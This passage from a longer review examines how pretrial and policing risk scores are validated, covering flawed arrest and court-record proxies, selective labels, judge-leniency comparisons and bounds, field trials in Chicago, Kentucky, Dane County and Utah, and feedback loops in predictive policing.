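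The race comparison is also less settled than the table suggests. When Fogliato and colleagues controlled for the weapon, the injury, the setting and other facts, the association between race and arrest was small for assaults, and its direction changed with the subset of crimes they examined. They also cite a study of crimes that Black and white people committed together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Differences between cities cannot explain that result, because the study compares people involved in the same crime. The gaps in the table could reflect police who put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or witnesses who distrust the police and don't cooperate. Low police effort and distrust would also discourage victims from reporting, and the FBI data cannot show how many crimes are missing for that reason.

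For drug and traffic offences, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. People who take part in a drug sale rarely report it to the police, so arrests depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Fogliato and colleagues point to ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences. The "new arrest" outcome in most pretrial studies counts a drug arrest and a robbery arrest alike, and the mix of the two determines which racial group's risk it overstates. Readers cannot tell which group that is if a study reports only total arrests.

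### The many reasons for an empty chair

A missed court date is less likely to go unrecorded than a crime, because the court that expects the defendant also keeps the record. But the record does not show why the defendant was absent. A person who fled the state gets the same entry as one who forgot the date, could not leave work, or was in jail in another county. A judge deciding on detention cares mainly about flight, and a text message or a bus ticket might prevent most of the other absences. A score fitted to all missed dates can therefore predict them accurately and still lead a court to jail people who needed a reminder.

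The court's reaction also affects the record, since the PSA counts only absences that led to a warrant or similar response. A judge may excuse a defendant whose lawyer phoned ahead, leaving nothing on the record, but issue a warrant for the same absence when the lawyer did not call. Because past missed court dates also raise the score, some of the tool's accuracy may come from identifying people whom courts tend not to excuse, and that would count as success in an accuracy study.

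Statisticians can try to model the errors in these records. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) presents software that treats the recorded outcome as an imperfect sign of the true one and estimates both together. Its example uses data on the Virginia pretrial tool and defines failure as a missed trial date or a new offence. Among released people, the estimated probability of a true failure averaged 19.4% for those with a recorded failure and 13.4% for those without. If these estimates are right, a recorded failure is only weak evidence of a true one. But the correction depends on the researchers' model of who fails, so they could not use it to grade the Virginia tool.

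### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Even perfect records of arrests and attendance would not show what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the problem of selective labels. Suppose judges in a county decide 1,000 cases and release 700 defendants, and police rearrest 140 of them before trial. An accuracy study would report a rearrest rate of 20%. With everyone released, the rate would have been 14% (140 of 1,000) if none of the 300 jailed defendants were rearrested, and 44% (440 of 1,000) if all of them were. The records are consistent with any rate in between. The range would be just as wide with a million defendants and the same proportions, because its width is the share of defendants in jail.

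The damage varies widely by score. The table divides the same 1,000 defendants by score, assuming that judges mostly jail people with high scores.

| Score | Defendants | Released | New arrest | Rate among released | Possible rate if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 380 | 38 | 10% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| Middle | 350 | 270 | 82 | 30% | 23% to 46% |
| High | 250 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 8% to 88% |
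| All | 1,000 | 700 | 140 | 20% | 14% to 44% |

The study gives strong evidence that people with low scores are low risk, but almost no information about people with high scores, whom a court might jail because of the tool. Based on these records alone, the high group could be safer than the low group. In the federal study described earlier, judges had not released about half of the defendants with scores, so the range of possible rates for that whole population would be about 50 percentage points wide.

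The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, if this holds, analysts can estimate those outcomes and calculate the accuracy of any score. But a judge also sees the defendant in person. If two people have identical files and the judge jails the one who threatened a witness in court, the released person's good behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed person would have done.

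This assumption is also hard to defend in medicine. Doctors' forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest influence which patients' recovery can be observed, and so may details that doctors notice at the bedside but never record. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues that, for these forecasts, standard tests on the observed patients are not enough.

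### Comparing lenient and strict judges

A better remedy uses differences in how often judges release defendants. In New York City, a supervising judge in each courthouse assigns bail judges to shifts, and defendants appear soon after arrest. Hardly anyone can steer a case to a particular judge, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants within the same courtroom and shift.

Suppose the strict judges in the example release 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 140 have a new arrest. The lenient judges release 850 of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 200 have a new arrest. An analyst removes the 150 of those 850 with the highest risk scores, as if the tool had jailed them. If 80 of the 150 had a new arrest, 120 remain among the other 700. Both groups now have 700 people, and the group chosen by score has 20 fewer new arrests. The analyst did not have to guess any outcomes, because the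 lenient judges had released all 850 defendants.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges in this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly meant missing court, so the proxy problem affects both figures.

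The comparison is weakened by the fact that the lenient judges had already jailed 150 people, partly on the basis of what they saw in court. The 700 people left at the end had therefore passed two screenings, by a judge and by the score. Decisions based on the score alone might have released some of the people whom even the lenient judges thought dangerous, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. For the same reason, the method cannot test a policy of releasing more people than the most lenient judges do.

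Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, compared judges to test the judges' own decisions, which the accuracy studies of pretrial tools could not do. They sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk of missing court. For each of the 25 busiest judges, they used the records of the most lenient judges to calculate the highest rate at which the people this judge jailed could have missed court if released. They counted a judge's choices as a mistake if no private information or degree of strictness could explain them. For example, a judge might jail people whose highest possible rate of missing court was below the observed rate among similar people the judge had released.

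At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made the mistake of reacting too little to differences in risk. The test resolves doubtful cases in the judges' favor, so the true share may be higher. However, it assumes that a judge's view of the harm of jail depends only on certain recorded facts, such as age and race. A judge who spared people with young children for humane reasons might therefore look mistaken. The cases date from 2008 to 2013, before New York's 2019 bail reform.

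### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tried to estimate what would have happened if judges had released every defendant, using 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. For each judge, they calculated the share of Black and of white defendants released, and the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again. They adjusted both for the courtroom and the shift.

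More lenient judges tended to have higher rates of misconduct among the people they released, presumably because they released riskier people. Arnold and colleagues fitted a line through the 268 points and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases every defendant. That judge's misconduct rate would be the average for the whole population.

The estimates of average misconduct depend on the shape of the extrapolation beyond the data. A straight line gave 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants, a quadratic curve gave 31.9% and 39.4%, and a more flexible method that relies mostly on the most lenient judges gave 34.6% and 43.6%. To check the extrapolation, the researchers used recorded facts to predict misconduct for every defendant, including those in jail, and tested whether extrapolating from the predictions for released defendants recovered the known average. The result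 was close, with the true average just outside the margin of error for white defendants and inside it for Black defendants. This is good evidence about the part of the risk that appears in the files, but the check cannot cover what judges saw only in court.

They then used these estimates to measure discrimination. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courtrooms and shifts. Among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, 4.2 to 5.4 points of that gap remained, and real differences in misconduct accounted for the rest. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applied the method to the pretrial detention of immigrants and by coincidence got the same range, 4.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the curve.

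All judge comparisons assume that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by releasing or jailing them. A judge who also sets stricter conditions, or who frightens people into attending court, violates this assumption. Many versions also assume that judges agree on who is riskiest and differ only in how much risk they accept, although Arnold and colleagues did not need that for their estimates. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) checked the usual assumptions on bail records from Philadelphia. The test rejected them for three of four types of offence, but not when all cases were pooled. A study that runs such a test only on its whole sample may therefore miss a violation.

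### Bounds instead of a single number

Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, examined what the New York figures could establish without line-fitting. In the example, the strict judges' records give a range of 14% to 44% for the rate among all defendants. The lenient judges' records give a range of 20% (200 of 1,000), if none of the 150 people they jailed would have had a new arrest, to 35%, if all of them would have. Both groups of judges saw similar defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 20% and 35%. Kolesár and colleagues applied this method to every judge in the data.

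| Estimate of misconduct if all were released | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among people actually released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Range with no judge comparison | 22.9% to 53.2% | 20.6% to 44.1% |
| Range from comparing judges | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |
| Arnold and colleagues, straight line | 40.0% | 33.8% |
| Arnold and colleagues, flexible method | 43.6% | 34.6% |

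The second row adds the whole jailed share to the recorded misconduct rate. Comparing judges narrowed the range for Black defendants from about 30 points to about 11. For white defendants, the rate among released people falls below the whole range, so it underestimates the rate for all white defendants. The flexible estimate for Black defendants is just above the top of the range but within the range's margin of error, which runs up to 49.1%. Kolesár and colleagues also put the discrimination measure between 4.0 and 8.2 points, and it stayed above zero even with sampling error, so Arnold and colleagues' main conclusion does not depend on which curve they chose.

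The bounds are uninformative about a policy that sounds more modest. Suppose the city told the strictest 90% of judges to release as many people as the most lenient 10% do. The misconduct rate among the newly released people could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the strict judges might choose people whom no judge now releases and whose behavior after release has never been observed. Kolesár and colleagues narrowed the range to between 44.9% and 58.0% for Black defendants by assuming that judges seldom disagree about whom to release. They took the rate of disagreement from appeal judges in São Paulo who had ruled on the same cases together. Nobody knows whether New York bail judges agree as often.

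Places without random assignment need another way to limit the possible rates. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating how far jailed and released people with the same recorded facts could differ, and reporting the range of accuracy that follows. In the example, an analyst might assume that jailed high scorers were at least as risky as released ones, and at most one and a half times as risky. The range of possible rates would then shrink from 8–88% to 40–56%. This narrowing comes entirely from the assumption, which the analyst cannot confirm from the records. Publishing the assumption at least lets a defence lawyer or a judge dispute it.

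An audit can sometimes show that a better rule exists even when some outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez compare a rule in use with every alternative that could use the same inputs. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the rule treats two groups. Under some conditions, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This could help in American employment law, where one question is whether a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer equally well. They were still developing the software and applications in October 2026.

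Judge comparisons work best on records from before a court adopts a tool, because they need judges who disagree. If every judge follows the same recommendation, lenient and strict judges make more similar decisions, which leaves little variation to compare. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which outcomes are observed only for people on one side of the score's cutoff.

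### Which validation results are most at risk

In most accuracy studies, the least trustworthy figures are the outcome rates for people with the highest scores. Few of these people are released, and those who are may have had something in their favour that the judge could see. If 40% of released high scorers had a new arrest, it doesn't follow that 40% of jailed high scorers would have had one if released. Claims about a tool's calibration for all defendants have the same weakness.

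The measured ranking accuracy (AUC) can be too low or too high. If judges jail the most dangerous people, the people they release are more alike, and the tool seems worse at ranking people than it is. This may have contributed to the poor results of the PSA's violence flag, since judges can see a violent charge and record without the flag. If judges jail many high scorers who would have caused no trouble, the published AUC is too high.

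Missing outcomes for jailed defendants and inaccurate arrest records both distort comparisons between racial groups. Judges in the New York data jailed about 30% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones, so the share of missing outcomes differs by race. Recorded arrests may also understate violence and overstate drug offending by different amounts in each group. Flores and colleagues found equal arrest rates for both races at each COMPAS score, which shows that the score predicts recorded arrests equally well for both. Showing that offending rates are also equal would require other evidence.

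Court records are a more reliable check on low scores. Where judges release almost everyone with a low score, the few people they detain cannot change the missed-court rate much, so the rates at the bottom of the PSA scale are probably close to the true rates under the court's own definition of a missed date. Findings about software errors are more reliable still, because inspectors can make them without outcome data, as the Dutch inspectors did with OxRec.

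## Field tests of whether using the predictions helps

A court or police department needs a field test to learn whether using a risk score leads to fewer people being shot or held in jail, because inspections and accuracy studies don't measure the effects of using the score.

### Chicago's first list

Saunders and colleagues' RAND study of Chicago's pilot is the main field test of a police list of named people. Version 1 of the list used a much simpler model than later versions, with two inputs based on co-arrests, in which police arrest two people together. Suppose police once arrested Andre with Ben, and separately arrested Ben with Carl. If someone kills Ben, Andre has a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and if someone kills Carl, Andre has a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links of both kinds over the past five years, weighted recent ones more heavily, and estimated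 the risk that the person would be the next victim.

The estimated risk rose increasingly fast with each additional link. For people with many links, it was thousands of times higher than the general public's, and Saunders and colleagues attributed this to the shape of the fitted curve. The developers capped the score at "500+".

Each police district was supposed to get the names of the 20 people with its highest scores, plus everyone who scored 500 or higher. Headquarters staff then reviewed the names, using their own intelligence about the people, and left out some of the highest scorers. Some districts had few high scorers, so their lists included people with lower scores. In March 2013 the department sent out 426 names, fewer than the 440 needed to give each of the 22 districts 20 names.

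District commanders were supposed to act on the names on the list but got little guidance on how. The researchers held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies and watched 48 presentations at the department's crime-strategy meetings. In about two-thirds of the presentations nobody mentioned the list, and in fewer than one in five did senior officers give any guidance about it. Some of that guidance was to stop arresting people on the list for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer, although the model had picked them out as likely victims.

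Most districts told officers to contact people on the list, either at home or when they came across them. Only one district had a formal programme. Its commander and someone from a non-profit organisation that coordinates services visited people on the list or their families to warn them of the risk. The researchers could not find out whether anyone then received services.

### Finding people to compare with the list

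The department would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers had to find a comparison group in its records. They started with 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one link to a homicide victim. Most were at much lower risk, with an average score of 30, compared with 269 for people on the list. The researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the people on the list in score, age, past arrests and contact with the police. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 273 people. Its average score was 209, still below the list's, so the researchers also adjusted for the difference.

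The table shows how the people on the list fared over the following year. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Likelihood relative to the comparison group | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 times | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 times | 0.64 to 3.89 |
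| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | 1.24 to 6.7 |

The study found no detectable change in victimisation, but this is weak evidence because the data are consistent with the list having cut shootings of its members by more than half or raised them by three-quarters. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a research centre's catalogue of policing studies, grades the work "rigorous" and its outcome "no evidence of effect". Readers could easily mistake that grade for evidence that the list had no effect, which a study of this size could not provide.

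The difference in arrests for shootings is based on few cases. Police arrested nine people from the list and five from the matched comparison group for shootings. The ratio would be 1.8 if the two groups were the same size, and about 1.2 if the five came from the equivalent of 273 people. The rest of the 2.88 comes from the statistical adjustments. The records showed when the shooting took place for only five of the nine arrests, and one of those five shootings happened before the list existed.

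People on the list were also about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with police during the year, although their chance of arrest was not clearly different. The extra contact explained almost none of the difference in arrests for shootings. Police told the researchers that they looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting, which would explain how the list could lead directly to arrests for shootings. According to Chicago magazine, the police superintendent said in 2016 that the department did not use the list to target people for arrest.

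The study could not rule out another explanation. Headquarters staff chose the names partly from intelligence that the researchers never saw. If staff tended to keep on the list people they already suspected of shootings, those people would have had more arrests for shootings even if nobody had used the list. Matching could not correct for this because it only balances what is in the records.

### Three of 405 victims

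Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed (0.7%), compared with 64 of the 17,754 people with links who were not on it (0.36%). By these raw counts, people on the list were about twice as likely to be killed. The paper's discussion gives the second rate as 0.036%, which would make the ratio ten times too large.

The counts also show a limit of the model itself. Of the 405 victims, 253 had an arrest record but no link to an earlier victim, and 85 had no arrest record. If police had listed everyone with a link, more than 18,000 people, they would still have missed 83% of the victims. Saunders and colleagues did not set out to test the model's validity, and the victim counts are not a clean test of it because police had already acted on the list.

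They also looked at homicides across the city, which fell after the list came into use in April 2013, but the list was probably not the cause. Using monthly figures since 2004 and allowing for season and trend, they estimated 3.9 fewer homicides a month from that date, against a monthly average of 38. They then ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation with false starting dates. A start in October 2012 gave a drop of 4.2 a month, and a start in February 2013 gave a drop of 6.3, although no list existed in either month. Homicides were already falling faster than the long-term trend before the list was introduced. The estimated drop was also too large to be a plausible effect of the list, because it would mean about 47 fewer killings a year from a programme that covered 426 people and did little for most of them.

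When the study came out, the department replied that its current version of the list was more than three times as accurate as the one studied. Jessica Saunders told Chicago magazine that a better list would probably not change the findings, because no intervention was tied to it: "it almost doesn't matter how good the list is". She was right that accuracy alone would not have helped, but the study cannot show whether a good list with a good programme would have worked, since the department may never really have tried that.

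### Judges who went back to their old habits

Unlike Chicago's commanders, judges have a specific decision to make with a score. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding on bail. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. By early 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges returned to what Stevenson called "their prior ways".

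A study of only the first few months would have reported a clear success, while one that compared only the start and end of the period might have reported the reverse. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes figures showing that, outside rural areas, judges released about 70% of defendants at the start of 2010 but only 55% by January 2016. That fall does not show that the score put more people in jail, because much else in the state's courts may have changed over six years, and a before-and-after comparison has no group of courts without the score to show what would have happened anyway.

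Results were similar in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, so judges paid attention to the scores at first. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. According to the summary of the study in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the expected gains in public safety did not appear.

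The judges' leniency may have been reasonable. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many judges also see it as a reason for a lighter sentence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that strict use of the scores would have led to relatively longer sentences for young defendants and a small increase in reoffending. So judges who depart from a score may be weighing things it leaves out rather than misjudging risk.

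### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids confusing the effect of the score with other changes over time, because cases with and without the score go through the same court in the same months. The trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score, which happened in half of the cases. The judge then chose between a signature bond (release without payment) and cash bail, which defendants had to deposit before release.

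Randomisation also gets around part of the selective-labels problem. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to offend, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly, but researchers can still calculate how much its frequency differs between two randomly assigned groups.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Judges with the score give 760 of them signature bonds, and 150 of those 760 have a new arrest. Judges without the score give 740 of them signature bonds, and again 150 have a new arrest. So 610 people in the first group and 590 in the second get signature bonds and have no new arrest. Because the defendants were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each group would have had no new arrest if given a signature bond. Whatever that number is, the judges with the score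 demanded cash unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people, without giving signature bonds to more people who were then arrested.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation from about 70% of cases to 75.5%, but it did not significantly change the overall error rate or the rate of either type of error. The share of defendants given cash bail was 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it.

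They also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score's recommendation in every case. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range for the difference. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, calling for cash bail in more than a third of cases, and following them would have meant more unnecessary bail. Whether that matters depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed offence. For violent offences, the judge alone did better even if one unnecessary bail was only about a third as bad as one missed offence. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting of the two errors from 1:100 to 100:1.

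The result is stronger evidence against the recommendation than against the PSA's three scores, because the county's own matrix turned the scores into a recommendation. A more lenient matrix would have produced fewer unnecessary demands for cash from the same scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and asked it for a decision. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's too, but a single prompt to a 2024 model is weak evidence about what current models would do.

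### No change in what defendants did

Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They reported that judges had moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% got signature bonds when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

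These changes had no visible effect on defendants' behaviour. With the score, 28% had a new arrest or similar offence on record before their case ended, compared with 27% without it. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities also differed little with and without the score. The trial was large enough to rule out a big effect, but a trial of its size would often miss a true change of one or two percentage points. It had roughly 4,700 cases, an estimate based on the 1,891 interim cases being about 40% of the total.

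Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons, both of which they call guesses. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where rates of missed court rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not if the judge set low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have lowered these rates by no more than about five percentage points, and by less if judges were already setting bail for some of those people.

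A third possibility is that the trial underestimated the effect because the same judges handled cases with and without the score. A judge who sees the score in half the cases may learn which facts raise or lower it, and use that knowledge in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores a related problem by reassigning some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges with various biases. The estimated effect of the score changed with the judges, so the result of a trial in one courthouse may not hold in another.

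In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), Clark-Bernhardt announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a score from January 3, 2020. The county made this change before it had the trial's results. At that time the two-year follow-up had barely started, and the final results were four years away.

### A second trial in Utah

A newer trial of the same tool, in four Utah counties, had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges make the first bail decision from the file alone, with no hearing, and a random half of defendants had a PSA score in the file. The figures below combine the published results for each type of decision.

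| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| New arrest or citation within two years | about 16% | about 17% |

Utah judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, the opposite of the pattern in Dane County. Seeing the score led the Utah judges to release about five more defendants in every hundred without bail. That increase is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in new arrests could easily be. The PSA may therefore have spared some people cash bail with little or no increase in crime. Even with the score, judges still required cash from 72% of the defendants the tool recommended for release, compared with 80% without it.

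Whether this counts as better judgement depends on the value placed on each outcome. Imai and colleagues, whose work received some funding from the PSA's sponsor, Arnold Ventures, assigned a range of weights to the harms of cash bail, new offences and unnecessary bail, and compared decisions with and without the score under each combination. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the decisions made with the score were better. For many combinations, the data did not show which decisions were better. The two trials of the PSA do not contradict each other, because a score moves judges towards its recommendation, which can make them stricter or more lenient depending on how strict they were before.

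*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. The Utah result fits that conclusion, but a change of five percentage points affects many people in a state that scores most of those it arrests.

### Trials of crime forecasts for places

Police can randomise places more easily than people, since no individual's file or reputation is at stake. A RAND trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, published in 2014, tested software that identified blocks at high risk of property crime. Police in the comparison areas used ordinary maps of past crime. Saunders and colleagues, one of whom had also led the Shreveport study, report that the trial found no reduction in crime compared with the maps. The Shreveport team suggested that the idea did not work, the trial was too small to detect an effect,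 or some police districts did not carry out the programme as planned.

A trial in Los Angeles, published by Mohler and colleagues in 2015, had a better result. An algorithm and the department's crime analysts each picked small areas for extra patrols. The algorithm better predicted where crime would happen, and patrols that followed its forecasts were associated with 7.4% less crime. The design isolates the value of the forecast well, because police patrolled the chosen places whichever method had chosen them. But the paper's authors included developers of predictive policing software, so an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

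Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, compared ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. Software picked three areas in each district, each about the size of a city block, for an eight-hour shift. Officers in one group were told about the areas at the start of the shift, a second group also had a marked car patrolling them, a third had an unmarked car, and the fourth policed as usual without the forecasts. In the summer of 2015, property crime in and around the forecast areas was 31% lower with marked cars than in the usual-practice districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues call this a substantial benefit in the abstract, but the result was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. The other two forecast groups had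 slightly more property crime than the usual-practice districts. In a second phase that winter, violent crime was higher in all three forecast groups than in the usual-practice districts, though again not significantly.

These intervals are wide because so little crime happens in a few city blocks during one shift. In the five usual-practice districts, the forecast areas and the blocks around them had 68 property crimes in the first phase and 24 violent crimes in the second. If marked cars prevented 31% of 68 crimes, five cars working eight hours a day for three months prevented about 21 crimes, or one for every 21 shifts. Even a clear fall in crime would not have shown that the forecasts helped, because the usual-practice districts had no extra car patrolling places that officers had picked themselves. A dedicated car might have prevented as much crime in any busy spot.

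### What each design can establish

A before-and-after study requires only that the agency have records from before the change, and it can follow a programme for years. This is how Stevenson saw the early gains in Kentucky fade, which a six-month trial would have missed. However, the effect of anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the score. Testing placebo dates is an easy way to expose a false success, but it cannot recover a real effect hidden by a rising crime rate.

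Matching needs good records of why some people received the treatment and others did not. Chicago could have made the evaluation much easier by following its own rule and listing everyone at or above a fixed score and nobody below it. The researchers could then have compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it, two groups that would have been nearly identical except for the list. They couldn't do this because headquarters changed the names by hand.

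Of the three methods, only a randomised trial accounts for differences nobody recorded. But it tests the score, staff and response together, and most of these trials compared that combination with ordinary practice. To show whether the prediction itself adds anything, a trial must also give the same response to people or places chosen in another way, as the Los Angeles trial did. For a list like Chicago's, one group could get caseworker visits because of their scores and another because local outreach workers had named them. Comparing the first group with a third that had high scores but no visits would show whether the visits work at all.

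### Why accurate scores may change nothing

A risk score estimates what will happen if officials do nothing, but a decision depends on how much an action would change the outcome. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of being arrested again if released without bail. With bail, the first defendant's chance would fall to 10%, while the second's would stay at 30%. A perfectly calibrated tool gives both the same score, and a judge who relies on it will treat them alike, even though bail would lower only the first defendant's risk.

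Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types by how they would behave with and without bail. Some would stay out of trouble either way, some would offend either way, some would offend only if released without bail, and some would offend only because of bail, for instance after losing a job in jail. Bail prevents crime only among the third type. They propose "triage scores" that would estimate the chance that a defendant is of each type and let a court specify how bad each mistake would be. They have described the method but have not yet built a score for any court to use. The method needs data on how similar defendants behaved under both decisions, which requires a trial like Utah's or judges who often disagree.

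Losses at each step between prediction and outcome can also reduce the overall benefit to almost nothing. In the invented city, 500 people will be shot, and 50 of them are among the 1,000 on the list. If caseworkers reach half of the people on the list and prevent one in five of the shootings that would otherwise have happened among them, they prevent five of 25 shootings. That is a tenth of the shootings on the list and 1% of those in the city. Preventing five deaths or serious injuries is probably still worth the programme's cost.

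No one could see this success in the data. The city's total would fall from 500 to 495, far less than it varies by chance from one year to the next. The share of people on the list who were shot would fall from 5% to 4.5%, but a randomised trial would need more than 25,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and the list has only 1,000. The effect would be easier to detect if the programme worked much better or reached nearly everyone on the list. A model that put twice as many future victims on the list would also help, but if caseworkers still reached half the list and the visits worked no better, it would prevent only five more shootings.

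## How predictions change the data used to check them

An agency that has not run a field test usually judges a score by the records collected after it starts using the score. Those records partly reflect what officials did because of the score, which can distort them in opposite directions.

Suppose a score flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom would commit an offence in the next year if officials did nothing. Police normally identify the offender in 40% of cases, so police records would list 40 offenders among the 1,000. Suppose also that closer surveillance would raise the identification rate to 60%, and that a support programme would prevent 30 of the 100 offences.

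| What officials do | Offenders among the 1,000 | Offenders in the records | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Watch the people more closely | 100 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Run the support programme | 70 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Both | 70 | 42 | 4.2% |

Surveillance makes the score look better at finding offenders even though nobody's behaviour has changed, while the support programme makes it look worse by preventing offences. Doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes. If officials use both surveillance and support, the two effects nearly cancel. An auditor would then find a recorded rate close to the expected 4% and might conclude that the score had changed nothing.

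Pretrial tools can have the same problem. If a study counts revoked release as a failure, as Yolo County's did, high scorers who get more release conditions also have more ways to fail.

The distortion lasts longer if developers use the new records to refit the score. After a year of surveillance, the refitted score will rate people like those on the list as riskier, which brings them more surveillance. If the agency instead spent the year supporting them successfully, the score will rate them as safer, and the agency may withdraw the help that was keeping them out of trouble.

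### Two districts and an urn

Retraining is easiest to follow in predictions about places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police station with one officer and two districts, A and B. It represents the station's crime records as an urn of balls, red for crimes recorded in A and black for those recorded in B.

Each morning the officer draws a ball at random from the urn, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. A district with 60% of the recorded crimes therefore gets about 60% of the patrols. If the officer discovers a crime, the station adds a ball of the same colour. If not, the urn stays as it was. Nobody records anything about the other district that day. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that an officer who visits a district discovers crime there at the true rate.

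Ideally each district's share of patrols would match its share of crime, so two districts with equal crime rates would get equal patrols. The urn does not tend toward that even split. Its mix of colours settles at a random value, and the probability of each value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. An officer who instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin each morning would eventually learn that the crime rates were equal.

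Suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B has 52.4% of the crime (11/21). The table shows how the new records change with the split of patrols between A and B.

| B's share of patrols | Chance of a discovery in A that day | Chance of a discovery in B that day | B's share of new records | B's share after the correction described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
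| 50% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

When patrols are split evenly, the new records are accurate. But they add slightly more black balls than red ones, so the officer goes to B more often. From then on, B's share of the new records is always a little higher than its share of the patrols, which pushes the patrols further towards B. The two shares match only when B gets every patrol, and Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn converges to that state with probability 1.

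The proof describes what happens in the long run, which would take an extremely long time to reach with crime rates this close. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the urn would typically need about 7,100 discoveries before B had 60% of the balls. That would take one officer more than 180 years of daily patrols, and reaching 90% would take over a trillion discoveries. Within any realistic period, the old records and early luck would matter more than the runaway process. The process speeds up if the crime rates differ more. It also speeds up if old records expire, as they do in commercial software, because each new discovery then counts for more.

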